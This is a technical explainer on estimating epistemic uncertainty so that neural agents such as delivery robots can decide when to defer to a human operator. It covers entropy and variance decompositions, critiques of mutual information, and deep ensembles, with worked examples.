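# Estimating epistemic uncertainty to decide when a neural agent should defer

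## Why would an agent need to know what it does not know?

A neural agent is a system in which a neural network chooses the actions, such as steering a vehicle, moving a robot arm, playing a game or issuing commands to other software. It learns from examples or from trial and error, and eventually meets a situation for which its training gave no useful guidance. One safeguard is deference, in which the agent stops acting on its own and passes the decision to a mentor (a person or a more reliable system) that takes over or advises. Deference requires a signal that the agent has reached the limits of its training, and the usual candidate is an estimate of the agent's uncertainty.

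The learned part of such an agent is its policy, the function that maps what the agent observes to what it does. A delivery robot's policy, for example, might take in camera images and wheel readings and output a speed and a steering angle. If its makers trained it only on recordings of human operators driving similar robots in dry weather, it will be in an unfamiliar situation when there is ice on the pavement. This is called distribution shift, a difference between the situations seen in training and those met in use.

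More data makes such gaps rarer but does not eliminate them. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) notes that even the most capable robot policies are highly sensitive to changes in lighting, object position and the wording of instructions, and expects deployed robots to encounter situations that cause errors, however much data they were trained on. In an experiment from *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023), a vehicle relied on a learned perception system to stay on a runway. When rain began, the system's estimates degraded immediately, and the vehicle ran off the runway in every trial.

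A person driving the robot remotely can notice the ice, but manufacturers would like to do without the remote driver. Jones (2026), in *Coco’s new delivery robot is hitting the streets*, reports on a company whose latest model no longer relies on one. Such a robot needs an onboard system that can detect the ice.

### Why an action always comes out

A person who steps on ice for the first time may hesitate, but an ordinary neural network has no equivalent response. It applies a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear functions to any input of the right size and always produces an output. If the policy chooses among a handful of actions, the last step is usually the softmax, which exponentiates each action's raw score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentiated scores. The results are positive and sum to one, so they look like probabilities whether the camera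 shows dry pavement, ice or a blocked view. The network cannot choose "none of these" unless a designer adds that option.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a very common class of networks can give one action nearly all the probability on inputs far from the training data. A ReLU network is one whose units pass positive values on unchanged and replace negative values with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and inside each region every raw score is a linear function of the input. Multiplying almost any input by larger and larger numbers eventually moves it into a region that extends to infinity, where it stays. From then on, the gap between the highest score and the others grows in proportion to the multiplier, and the probability of the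 leading action approaches 1. With two actions, a gap of 1 gives the leading action a probability of 73 percent, and a gap of 5 gives it more than 99 percent.

The theorem concerns inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not apply directly to images from a robot's camera, whose pixel values are bounded. The defect is also not common to all models. Hein and colleagues show that radial basis function networks, whose scores fade with distance from the training examples, give the options almost equal probabilities far from those examples. But the theorem does mean that the network's own output probabilities cannot be trusted in general as a warning. Where the theorem applies, a rule that rejects inputs with a low top probability will accept the inputs farthest from the training data.

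### A score, a threshold and two ways to be wrong

The device that starts deference is the trigger. In its basic form it computes an uncertainty score u(s) in the current state s and compares it with a threshold τ:

- if u(s) ≤ τ, the agent carries out the action its policy proposes;
- if u(s) > τ, the agent defers.

Designers set τ in advance, for instance from the scores seen during training. Suppose τ is 0.3 for the delivery robot. On dry pavement the score stays around 0.05 and the robot drives. At a corner where a dark sheen covers the ground, the score rises to 0.7, above τ, so the robot stops and a remote operator steers it around the ice. Commercial practice is similar. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, explained in Fortune (2025) that autonomous vehicles generally stop and ask for remote assistance when they cannot decide what to do.

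The trigger can fail in two ways. In a missed alarm, the robot continues when it should stop. Suppose a thin layer of snow hides the ice, the scene resembles pale, dry pavement, and the score is 0.1. The robot drives on and slides into the road. In a needless alarm, the robot stops when it could safely continue. If a child has covered the pavement in chalk drawings and the score is 0.5, the robot stops and the operator finds nothing wrong.

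Robotaxis have shown what can happen when a vehicle keeps driving after it should have stopped. In April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio, and the water swept it into a creek. Crews recovered it four days later (WPXI, *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis*, 2026). The company then recalled 3,791 vehicles whose software could let them slow down and then enter standing water on higher-speed roads (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, 2026). These reports describe the defect only by its effects, so the case illustrates the harm a missed alarm can cause without showing that any particular uncertainty score failed.

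A robot can resume its trip after a needless alarm, but after a missed one it may act wrongly and damage itself or others, or reach a state that no later decision can undo. An alarm one second after a slide begins is of very little use. Missed alarms are also harder to learn from, because a mentor receives every needless alarm and can record it, whereas a missed alarm comes to light only if something visibly goes wrong.

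Setting the threshold too low would send the operator too many needless calls. Suppose the robot makes 10,000 decisions a day, of which 10 are dangerous, and the trigger catches 9 of those but also fires on 1 percent of the harmless ones. The operator receives about 109 calls, of which about 100 are needless. Distribution shift makes this worse because it tends to affect a whole fleet at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. The software treats these as four-way stops, but vehicles sometimes requested confirmation first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a spike in these requests created a backlog, and the resulting delays added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

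Deferring can also replace one hazard with another, as when a robot stops in the middle of a crossing to wait for its operator. Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, give the example of a drone that should land when its object detector becomes unreliable, but not on a busy road. A trigger for deferring is therefore useful only if the behavior that follows it is safe.

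### Calibration and ranking

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If it gives each of 100 decisions a 90 percent probability of success, it is calibrated at that level if about 90 succeed and overconfident if only 70 do.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half, so a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1 and chance performance is 0.5. For a trigger, the positive cases are the decisions that go wrong. Suppose the robot makes five decisions. The two that fail have uncertainty scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and the three that succeed have 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Of the six possible pairs of a failure and a success, the failure has the higher score in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or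 about 0.83.

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for ranking its predictions by how likely they are to be right. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, compare two imaginary models that forecast share prices. Model A is right 95 percent of the time and gives every forecast a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right only 40 percent of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong.

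| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 40% |
| Confidence when right | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| Confidence when wrong | 0.95 | 0.4 |
| Average gap between confidence and accuracy | 0 | 0.4 |
| AUROC for finding errors | 0.5 | 1 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can pick out its errors because a trigger based on its confidence would defer either always or never. A confidence threshold of 0.5 removes every mistake from Model B, even though that model is badly calibrated. However, a robot using Model B would call for help on 60 percent of its decisions. Model B is the better choice if the mentor is patient and accidents would be ruinous, but it is probably unusable if one operator supervises a thousand robots.

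Recalibration can change how a model's confidence scores rank its inputs. Temperature scaling, a popular method, divides the raw scores by a constant before the softmax, and with three or more options this can change which of two inputs has the higher top probability. Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling mostly improved the AUROC of image classifiers. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) argues that rescaling only moves the threshold, because only the order of the scores affects which failures a detector finds. That is correct for any rescaling that preserves the order, which temperature scaling does not always do.

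Calibration is still useful because a designer needs the actual probability of a crash, not just a ranking of decisions by risk, to weigh that risk against the cost of an operator's time. Both calibration and AUROC describe a model on a particular set of test cases. An AUROC of 0.95 on dry pavements does not show how well the same uncertainty score will rank decisions on ice.

### Which uncertainty the score should measure

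A robot may be unable to predict what happens next for two different reasons. Suppose a pedestrian walks towards it and could pass on either side. The robot has met thousands of pedestrians, and meeting a thousand more would not tell it which side this one will choose. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from randomness in the outcome itself and would remain even with full knowledge of the process. Now suppose the robot reaches ice, which it never encountered in training. Its uncertainty about what will happen there is epistemic, meaning that it comes from what the model does not know, and experience with ice would reduce it.

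The right response depends on which kind of uncertainty the agent faces. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey of agents built on large language models, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out that an ambiguous request is a reason to ask for clarification, whereas a gap in the model's knowledge is a reason to look the matter up or defer. A score that mixes the two cannot by itself show which response is right. Similarly, the robot's operator has seen ice before and can help with it, but has no better idea than the robot which way the pedestrian will turn. Most research on deference therefore focuses on epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty can still be dangerous, since a known one-in-five chance of a collision is a good reason to stop, with or without a mentor.

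Galil and colleagues trace the option of declining to answer to work by Chow in 1957. Its place in AI safety owes much to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, in which Amodei and colleagues (2016) listed robustness to distribution shift among five research problems about accidents. They wanted a model that often performs well in a new environment and, when it does not, "knows when it is performing badly", so that it can act conservatively or ask a person. Their examples were a cleaning robot that moves from a factory to an office and washes the office pets with soap, and an agent that overloads a power grid because it wrongly but confidently registers a shortage. They also noted that an agent may have to make too many risky decisions, or make them too fast, for people to check each one, so the agent itself must be a good judge of which decisions need checking.

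The trigger must fire before the mistake, but a detector can score well even if its warnings come too late. Agia counts a detection as correct if the warning comes at any point in a run that fails, and therefore also reports the time of detection. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right, then moved the coin. When they used the agent's uncertainty about which action to take as the trigger, the agent asked for help mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin.

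An agent must also defer for the right reason. Suppose the robot stops at an icy corner because its camera has never recorded the shop front there, rather than because of the ice. The test log will show a success, but the robot will slide on the next patch of ice outside a familiar shop.

The trigger for deferring must also work in situations the training data don't cover, which is the hardest requirement to meet. The uncertainty estimator is usually learned too, and its designers chose the threshold using situations they already had. Amodei and colleagues warned that safety checks of this kind may fail silently once the world differs enough from the training set. For example, if a robot trained without ice encounters it, the robot's policy and the uncertainty score that should stop it may both be wrong.

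## How is ignorance told apart from noise?

The delivery robot may estimate a 50 percent chance that its wheels will grip unfamiliar ice and a 50 percent chance that a pedestrian will step left. The first uncertainty is epistemic and the second is aleatoric, but both outputs are 0.5, so a deferral trigger that uses only the output must treat them alike.

Let x be what the agent observes, y the outcome it has to predict, and p\*(y|x) the true probability of that outcome given that observation. Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty that remains even when p\* is known exactly. Epistemic uncertainty is the model's lack of knowledge of p\*, so it is zero for a model that has p\* exactly right, even if p\* divides the probability evenly among several outcomes. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds together, uses similar definitions and adds that aleatoric uncertainty can be reduced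 by measuring additional features, but not by collecting more examples of the same kind. Whether uncertainty counts as noise or ignorance therefore depends on the sensors. If the robot's camera films only the pedestrian's shoes, her next step may be almost as hard to predict as a coin toss, whereas a camera that also films her face could remove much of that uncertainty.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, relay the example of a weather forecaster. She can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50 percent, or she can estimate it at 20 percent but be very unsure of that estimate because she has little data. To express the difference, she needs to give a probability and indicate how sure she is of it.

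A neural network with one output distribution gives a probability for each outcome but not how far those probabilities may be from the correct ones, and no later processing of the distribution can recover this. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) give a short proof in *The Illusion of Certainty*. They measure epistemic error by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the extra penalty, on a logarithmic scale, for using the prediction p when p\* is correct. For any prediction over K possible outcomes, the truth may equal the prediction, which makes the error zero. The truth may also be that the outcome with the lowest predicted probability always happens. That probability is at most 1/K, so the error is then at least ln K. Because both truths are compatible with the same prediction, no formula applied to the prediction alone can determine which one holds.

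The usual way to tell ignorance apart from noise is to use a second-order distribution, a probability distribution over probability distributions. The designer considers many models that fit the training data, each with its own parameters θ and prediction p(y|x,θ). The posterior weights each model by how well it fits the data. A deep ensemble approximates the posterior with a handful of separately trained networks, and an evidential network outputs a second-order distribution directly.

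### The entropy decomposition

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. For a distribution p it is

H(p) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y),

where the sum runs over all outcomes. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is 0 when one outcome is certain and ln K when K outcomes are equally likely, so a fair coin has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693 nats.

Let p̄(y|x) be the average of the models' predictions, weighted by the posterior, and let E stand for that same weighted average over θ. Then

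H(p̄(y|x)) = E[H(p(y|x,θ))] + I(y;θ|x).

The left side is the total uncertainty, the entropy of the average prediction. The first term on the right is the expected entropy, the average of the entropies of each model's prediction. Researchers take it as the aleatoric part because it is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if we knew which model was right. The last term is the mutual information between the outcome and the parameters, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty. It equals the average KL divergence of the individual predictions from their mean, so it is zero exactly when all the models agree.

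Suppose two equally weighted models each predict the probabilities of two outcomes, grip and slip. If both assign 0.5 to each outcome, their average prediction is also 0.5/0.5, with a total entropy of 0.693. Each model's own entropy is also 0.693, so the mutual information is 0. If instead one model assigns 0.99 to grip and 0.01 to slip, and the other does the reverse, the average and total entropy stay the same, but each model's own entropy is only 0.056. The remaining 0.637 is mutual information.

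In a three-class simulation in *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (2026), total entropy did not distinguish ignorance from noise. It reached its maximum both at a point where all three labels were equally likely and at a distant point where the label was fully determined.

### The variance decomposition

Variance divides in a similar way. For one outcome c, let y_c equal 1 if c happens and 0 if it does not, and let p_c be the probability that a given model assigns to c. Then

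Var(y_c) = E[p_c(1 − p_c)] + Var(p_c).

The first term on the right is the variance due to chance alone under each model, averaged across models, and the second is the variance of p_c across models. In the example where both models assign 0.5, the total of 0.25 is entirely aleatoric. When one assigns 0.99 and the other 0.01, the aleatoric part falls to 0.0099 and the variance across models is 0.2401.

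The same law applies to quantities such as distances. If each model predicts a mean μ and a variance σ² for how far the robot will slide, the total variance is E[σ²] + Var(μ). Suppose one model predicts a slide of 1 metre and another 5 metres, both with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The aleatoric part is 1 m² and the epistemic part is 4 m², so most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is right.

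### Why deference usually follows the epistemic part

For an agent that can call for help, mutual information is the expected reduction in log loss if a mentor who knows the right model made the prediction instead. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a prediction gave to what happened. The agent's expected log loss, by its own estimate, is the total entropy, and the mentor's is the expected entropy. On a fair coin, the mentor cannot reduce this loss, because no one can predict better than 0.5/0.5. When the two models are opposed, the mentor removes 0.637 of the 0.693 nats.

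Real mentors do not fit this picture exactly. An operator with a second camera may resolve what is pure noise to the robot. The operator may also know no more than the robot about a new type of paving. High mutual information indicates that someone could know better, but not necessarily that this mentor does.

It can also make sense for an agent to defer when nobody could predict the outcome better. Suppose a shortcut across a tram line saves four minutes and carries a well-established 2 percent chance of a collision. All the models predict 0.02, so the mutual information is zero. Even the total entropy is only 0.098 nats, far below that of a harmless coin toss. A trigger based on either quantity would let the robot cross. An operator has no better forecast, but may have the authority to refuse the risk or may know another route. Hüllermeier and Waegeman remark that the source of uncertainty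 may be irrelevant to an agent that is forced to decide, and here it matters much less than the size of the possible harm. A designer can cover such risks with a second trigger that multiplies the probability of each harm by its severity.

### Should complete ignorance score highest?

In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022), Wimmer, Sale and colleagues questioned whether mutual information measures ignorance at all. They listed properties a sound measure should have and checked the entropy decomposition against them. One property is that epistemic uncertainty should be greatest when the second-order distribution is uniform. For a coin of unknown bias, a uniform distribution treats every probability of heads from 0 to 1 as equally likely, a customary way to express complete ignorance.

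Mutual information fails this test. The table gives the values for four beliefs about a coin, with entropies in nats.

| Belief about the probability of heads | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Variance across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| Either 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 | 0.240 |
| Anything from 0 to 1 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 | 0.083 |
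| Either 0 or 1 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.250 |

Mutual information is 0.193 nats for a uniform belief about the coin's bias and 0.693 nats, the maximum, for a belief split evenly between "always heads" and "always tails". Yet someone with the split belief is sure that the coin always lands the same way, and so knows a good deal about it. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

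The figure is low because most biases between 0 and 1 leave the toss noisy, so a person who learned the exact bias would still face 0.5 nats of uncertainty on average. If the score is meant to estimate how much an informed mentor could improve the next prediction, 0.193 is correct. The criticism is stronger if the score is meant to detect unfamiliar situations. An agent with no idea at all may get a lower score than one undecided between two definite hypotheses, so a threshold that works for the second agent may fail to flag the first.

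Wimmer and colleagues also require that the score stay the same when a belief shifts to higher or lower probabilities without changing its spread. Mutual information violates this requirement too. Two models that assign probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 have a mutual information of 0.020 nats, while two that assign 0 and 0.2, which are equally far apart, have 0.075 nats. Whether that is a defect depends on the application. If the outcome is a crash, the difference between 0 and 20 percent probably deserves more attention than the difference between 40 and 60 percent.

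They object to treating total uncertainty as the sum of its epistemic and aleatoric parts because this fails at the start of learning. A learner with no data should have the highest possible total and epistemic uncertainty. If both measures use the same scale, subtracting one from the other leaves zero aleatoric uncertainty, even if the outcome is as noisy as a fair coin. Ideal measures would therefore not be additive, and the difference between total and epistemic uncertainty could at best be a lower bound on the true noise.

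One reply is to replace entropy with variance. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, adopt Sale and colleagues' variance decomposition, which treats each label separately, and state that it avoids the violations. It does so for sideways shifts, because moving every prediction by the same amount leaves the variance unchanged, but not for the uniform belief. In the last column of the table, complete ignorance scores 0.083, lower than the 0.250 for opposed certainties.

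No measure can satisfy everything on the list. Wimmer and colleagues also want epistemic uncertainty to rise when a belief spreads out around the same mean. A uniform belief about a coin's bias can be spread this way by tossing each possible coin once and replacing its bias with 1 if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. On average every coin keeps its bias, so the mean is unchanged, but the belief is now split between 0 and 1. A measure that always rises with spreading must rank this split belief above the uniform one, but the list also requires the uniform belief to rank highest. Wimmer and colleagues say mutual information breaks the spreading rule too, but their example changes the mean from 0.7 to 0.5. When the mean is fixed, spreading leaves the total entropy unchanged and lowers the expected entropy, so mutual information rises.

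### Choosing the measure by the loss

If the axioms conflict, we need another way to choose between the measures. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) starts from the decision the agent has to make and the loss for each possible outcome. The agent's uncertainty is then the loss it expects from its best action, given its current beliefs. With squared error as the loss, the best numerical guess is the mean and the expected loss is the variance. With log loss, the best probabilistic forecast is the belief itself and the expected loss is the entropy. The reducible part of the uncertainty is the amount by which new data would lower this expected loss.

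Variance and entropy may both be the wrong measures for a robot that can only drive or stop. Suppose that stopping causes 5 units of delay, and that driving causes 100 if the wheels slip and none otherwise. If one model puts the chance of slipping at 0.2 and another at 0.9, the mutual information is substantial, at 0.275 nats. But the expected delay from driving is 20 under one model and 90 under the other, so the robot should stop whichever model is right. Now suppose the models assign 0.01 and 0.08. The mutual information is only 0.016, and the average chance of slipping is 0.045, so the robot drives, with an expected delay of 4.5. If it learned which model was right, it would drive under the first and stop under the second, which would reduce the average delay to 3. A trigger based on mutual information would thus call the operator in the first case, where advice can't improve the decision,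 but not in the second, where it can.

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, extend the argument to a wide family of losses. In their account, measures of uncertainty follow from modelling decisions and need no axioms of their own. They imagine outcomes drawn from the model's own predictions and compute the loss that the true distribution would incur on them. Averaged over models, this loss always splits into three terms, and for log loss these are

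KL(p̄ ‖ p\*) + mutual information + expected entropy.

The usual decomposition therefore reappears with an added bias term, the divergence between the average prediction and the truth. Other losses produce other pairs of measures, many of which researchers had proposed separately. On this view, the dispute over the coin is about what the predictions are for, and a designer can often settle that more easily than a dispute about axioms.

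The agent cannot calculate the bias term because it does not have p\*, and choosing the right loss does not reveal an error that all the models share. For example, suppose both models assign 0.99 to grip and the true probability is 0.1. The mutual information is zero and the expected entropy is 0.056 nats, but the bias is about 2.2 nats.

### Do the two estimates separate in practice?

Even in principle, regions with more noise tend to have more epistemic uncertainty, because noisier outcomes take more data to learn. After 25 tosses, an estimate of a coin's bias has a standard error of 0.1 if the coin is fair, but only about 0.02 if it lands heads 1% of the time. *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* (2026) treats scarce examples and noisy training labels as two sources of epistemic uncertainty and compares an estimator that captures scarcity with one that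 captures both. The two estimators' scores were correlated, but comparing them still helped to distinguish test cases whose group had noisy labels in training from cases whose group was missing from training.

Ignorance also distorts estimates of the noise. Wimmer and colleagues trained image classifiers on between 1 and 100 percent of two datasets. The noise in the images does not depend on how many a network has seen, yet in three of four cases the estimated aleatoric part began high and fell as the training set grew. In another experiment, they trained networks to distinguish tall rectangles from wide ones and then showed them irregular polygons. With an ensemble, both the aleatoric and epistemic estimates rose. With a Laplace approximation, which places a bell-shaped posterior around the weights of a single trained network, almost all of the increase was in the epistemic part.

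The coin of unknown bias helps explain why mutual information can also be inaccurate. If the coin always lands heads, unlimited tosses would remove all 0.693 nats of uncertainty, and if it is fair they would remove none. The mutual information of 0.193 nats is an average over the biases possible under the model, and it may be far from the true value for a particular coin. Bickford Smith and colleagues tested this with very simple models that update exactly and are certain to converge to the truth given enough data. With few data, mutual information was still a coarse estimate of how much uncertainty further data would eventually remove. It was closer to the amount of information a single new observation would provide about the model's parameters. That may be why it works well for choosing which examples to label next, a task in which it outperformed total entropy.

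Tomov and colleagues studied how language models answer questions with more than one right answer, such as a request for one essential component of the fire triangle, where heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct. They approximated the true distribution by counting how often each answer appears with the subject of the question in Wikipedia, and defined epistemic error as the KL divergence of the model's answers from those counts. Their ensemble consisted of three language models of different makes, with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Their score extends AUROC to errors of different sizes, so 0.5 is again chance.

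On TriviaQA, a set of questions with a single right answer, the ensemble's mutual information scored between 0.85 and 0.87. On two sets of ambiguous questions, it scored only 0.50–0.51 and 0.58–0.60. Estimators based on repeated sampling from one model, or on a model's internal activations, also did badly, scoring no higher than 0.67 on either set. Tomov and colleagues explain the difference mathematically. Mutual information cannot exceed total entropy. If only one answer is right, high entropy means that this answer cannot have received a high probability, so high mutual information guarantees a sizeable error. This guarantee does not hold when several answers are right. For example, three models that are each certain of a different answer have the highest possible mutual information, but if the three answers are equally good, the models' average is exactly right.

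One can object that such an ensemble is right only by luck, and that mutual information is supposed to measure doubt rather than error. The definition of error is also debatable. It counts a model that always answers "oxygen" about the fire triangle as badly mistaken for ignoring heat and fuel, even though the answer is never wrong and the model would need no mentor for many tasks. Still, relying on disagreement among models to reveal ignorance is a problem when a task allows several good actions, as driving and conversation usually do. Some estimators can also fail when there is only one right answer. Grünefeld and colleagues derived epistemic variance from the gradients of one network, and on TriviaQA it detected wrong answers at close to chance.

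The broadest test, in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024), applied the entropy decomposition to twelve methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For every method, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates ranked the images in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99 (1 means identical order). Some correlation is expected, because ambiguous images are rarer in the training data and both estimates are close to zero whenever all the models confidently agree. Using a related decomposition, Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that the data could account for a correlation of at most 0.45. Artificially adding more epistemic uncertainty to the dataset did not lower the correlations much.

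They had more success with two unrelated scores. The Mahalanobis method measures how far an image lies from the training data in the network's internal representation. Its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with those of an ordinary classifier. The Mahalanobis method detected corrupted images best, but it had been tuned on corruptions of exactly the strength used in that test, and its advantage vanished at the next severity level.

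An agent can sometimes decide when to defer without separating ignorance from noise. When Mucsányi and colleagues let the classifiers decline the images they were least sure of, nearly all the methods performed about equally well, and few beat an ordinary network's confidence. The exception was the Mahalanobis method, which could not tell right answers from wrong ones on familiar images. An agent that has to catch both ordinary mistakes and unfamiliar situations may therefore need a separate score for each.

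## How do ensembles turn disagreement into a measure of ignorance?

Both ways of separating ignorance from noise need several models that fit the training data. A deep ensemble supplies them by brute force: a designer trains the same kind of network several times and compares the results. Researchers had long used ensembles to raise accuracy when Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed them as a way to measure uncertainty. The leading methods at the time were Bayesian networks, which learn a distribution over weights but are harder to build and slower to train. An agent can use an ensemble as follows:

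1. Give each of M networks its own random starting weights. The 2016 paper recommends M = 5.
2. Train each network separately on the whole training set, shuffled in its own random order. The loss should be lowest, on average, when the predicted distribution equals the true one, as log loss is.
3. Feed the same new input to all M networks.
4. Average their predictions.
5. Measure how far the individual predictions spread around the average.

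For numerical predictions, each network outputs a mean and a variance, and the variance decomposition combines them. In a test with 20 noisy points from a cubic curve, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that the spread of point predictions measured total uncertainty less well than a learned variance did. This is unsurprising because the spread leaves out the noise, but that omission also makes it attractive for deciding when to defer.

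Members agree on familiar inputs because training pushes them all towards the same recorded answers. Suppose two training examples map 0 to 0 and 1 to 1. Then x, x² and x³ all fit perfectly. At an input of 0.5 they give 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, but at an input of 3 they give 3, 9 and 27. Networks with different random starts can likewise learn different functions that fit the same data. However, they aren't guaranteed to diverge on unfamiliar inputs, because they share an architecture and a training procedure. If the procedure favors the simplest function, all five networks may learn x and answer 3 for an input of 3 when the correct answer is 9.

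Suppose the delivery robot has five policies, each of which outputs a steering command between −1 (full left) and 1 (full right).

| Road | Commands | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.10, 0.11, 0.09, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| Unfamiliar | −0.3, 0.2, 0.0, 0.4, −0.1 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

With a threshold of 0.05, the robot drives on the familiar road and defers on the unfamiliar one. The mean command alone would not reveal the problem, since 0.04 is almost straight ahead. However, five members give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If their commands were random draws from a bell curve, the estimate would typically be off by about a third. That error hardly matters when the two roads' scores differ by a factor of 40, but it can change the decision when a score is close to the threshold.

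### Actions, values and predicted states

Most agents control more than one thing at once. Petrazzini and Antonelo (2026), in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies*, trained five networks to copy an expert in a simulated racing game with two controls, one for steering and one for throttle and brake. They summarized the disagreement in a covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of each control and a measure of how the two vary together. Their score for a proposed action a is

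u(s,a) = aᵀ Σ(s) a.

This is the variance of the members' commands along the direction of a, multiplied by the squared length of a. A trigger based on this score would miss any disagreement when the proposed action is to coast straight ahead, because both controls are then zero and so is the score. The sum of the two variances avoids this problem because it does not depend on a.

Petrazzini and Antonelo used the score to set the agent's reward during training. The agent earned +1 when the score was at or below the 98th percentile of the scores on the expert's data, and −1 otherwise. For one type of learner, the score often stayed below that threshold even while the car was driving badly or had left the track. A trigger with the same score and threshold would have missed those failures. They trained each configuration only once, so it is unclear how often this would happen.

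Members can also disagree about the value of an action, meaning the total future reward the agent can expect after taking it. Comparing expected values alone can hide disagreement about risk. Suppose one network predicts that a shortcut will bring a reward of 9 or 11 with equal probability, while another predicts 0 or 20. Both expect 10, so they seem to agree. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, use an earlier method that compares whole distributions of returns. Each member predicts the return θ_τ at a series of quantiles τ, such as the lower and upper halves of the outcomes. Then

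epistemic part = average over τ of the variance of θ_τ across members;

aleatoric part = variance over τ of the average θ_τ across members.

In the example, the members predict 9 and 0 for the lower half and 11 and 20 for the upper half. The variance across members is 20.25 in both halves, so the epistemic part is 20.25. The members' average predictions for the two halves are 4.5 and 15.5, and the variance of these averages, 30.25, is the aleatoric part.

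Carrasco-Davis and colleagues used these quantities to choose which past experiences an agent should learn from again. They added the distance between the ensemble's prediction and a target computed from the reward received, because members can agree on a wrong value. An agent deciding whether to defer cannot make that correction, because it receives the reward only after acting.

A dynamics model predicts what the agent will observe next, given its current situation and a proposed action. Haklidir (2026), in *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?*, trained five such models in a driving simulator and measured their disagreement by the average squared distance between pairs of predictions:

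u = 2/(N(N−1)) · Σ ‖ô_i − ô_j‖²,

where the sum runs over all pairs of the N members. Applied to the five commands on the unfamiliar road, this formula gives 0.146. If each member predicts a distribution, a designer can compare the distributions directly. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, do so with a variant of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, whose standard form is the same quantity as the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of member.

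Whether an agent defers can depend on what the ensemble members predict. Five dynamics models may disagree about where the wind will blow some leaves, while five policies all select driving straight on. Disagreement about value is closest to what the operator cares about, but its usefulness depends on the quality of the reward function the agent learned from.

### Disagreement without ignorance, and ignorance without disagreement

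Suppose a bollard stands in the middle of the pavement, and the robot's human demonstrators passed it on the left and on the right equally often. If each of the five policies picks a side, three may steer −0.5 and two 0.5. The standard deviation is then 0.49, twice that on the unfamiliar road, even though the robot has seen the bollard many times and either action is safe. Petrazzini and Antonelo warn that when policies can represent several valid actions, their disagreement may reflect this kind of ambiguity.

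Simpler policies can fail in the opposite way. A network that outputs one command and minimizes squared error learns the average of the demonstrations, which is 0. With enough data, all five members learn this average, so they show no disagreement even though they all steer into the bollard. A designer can avoid both failures by having each member output probabilities for left and right. If every member assigns 0.5 to each, the mutual information is zero, and a policy that samples from these probabilities passes the bollard safely.

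Disagreement is also limited to what the members predict. Haklidir hid each nearby vehicle at random, independently at each step, and in the most severe setting half of them were missing at any moment. The models' disagreement was meant to control how strongly the driving agent imitated a teacher that could see everything. But the disagreement fell quickly, and the imitation strength reached its minimum within about 3,000 of 50,000 training steps. Haklidir calls this "observability blindness". It happened because the hidden vehicles' features were zero in both the inputs and the targets, so the models had nothing to disagree about.

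His proposed remedy, which he did not test, is to train the ensemble to predict the full scene, including the hidden vehicles. This may not be enough, because with plenty of data, networks that minimize squared error would converge on the same average position for a hidden car. The uncertainty would show up in a predicted variance rather than in disagreement, so a trigger based on disagreement alone would not call an operator who could see the car.

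### Making the spread resemble a posterior

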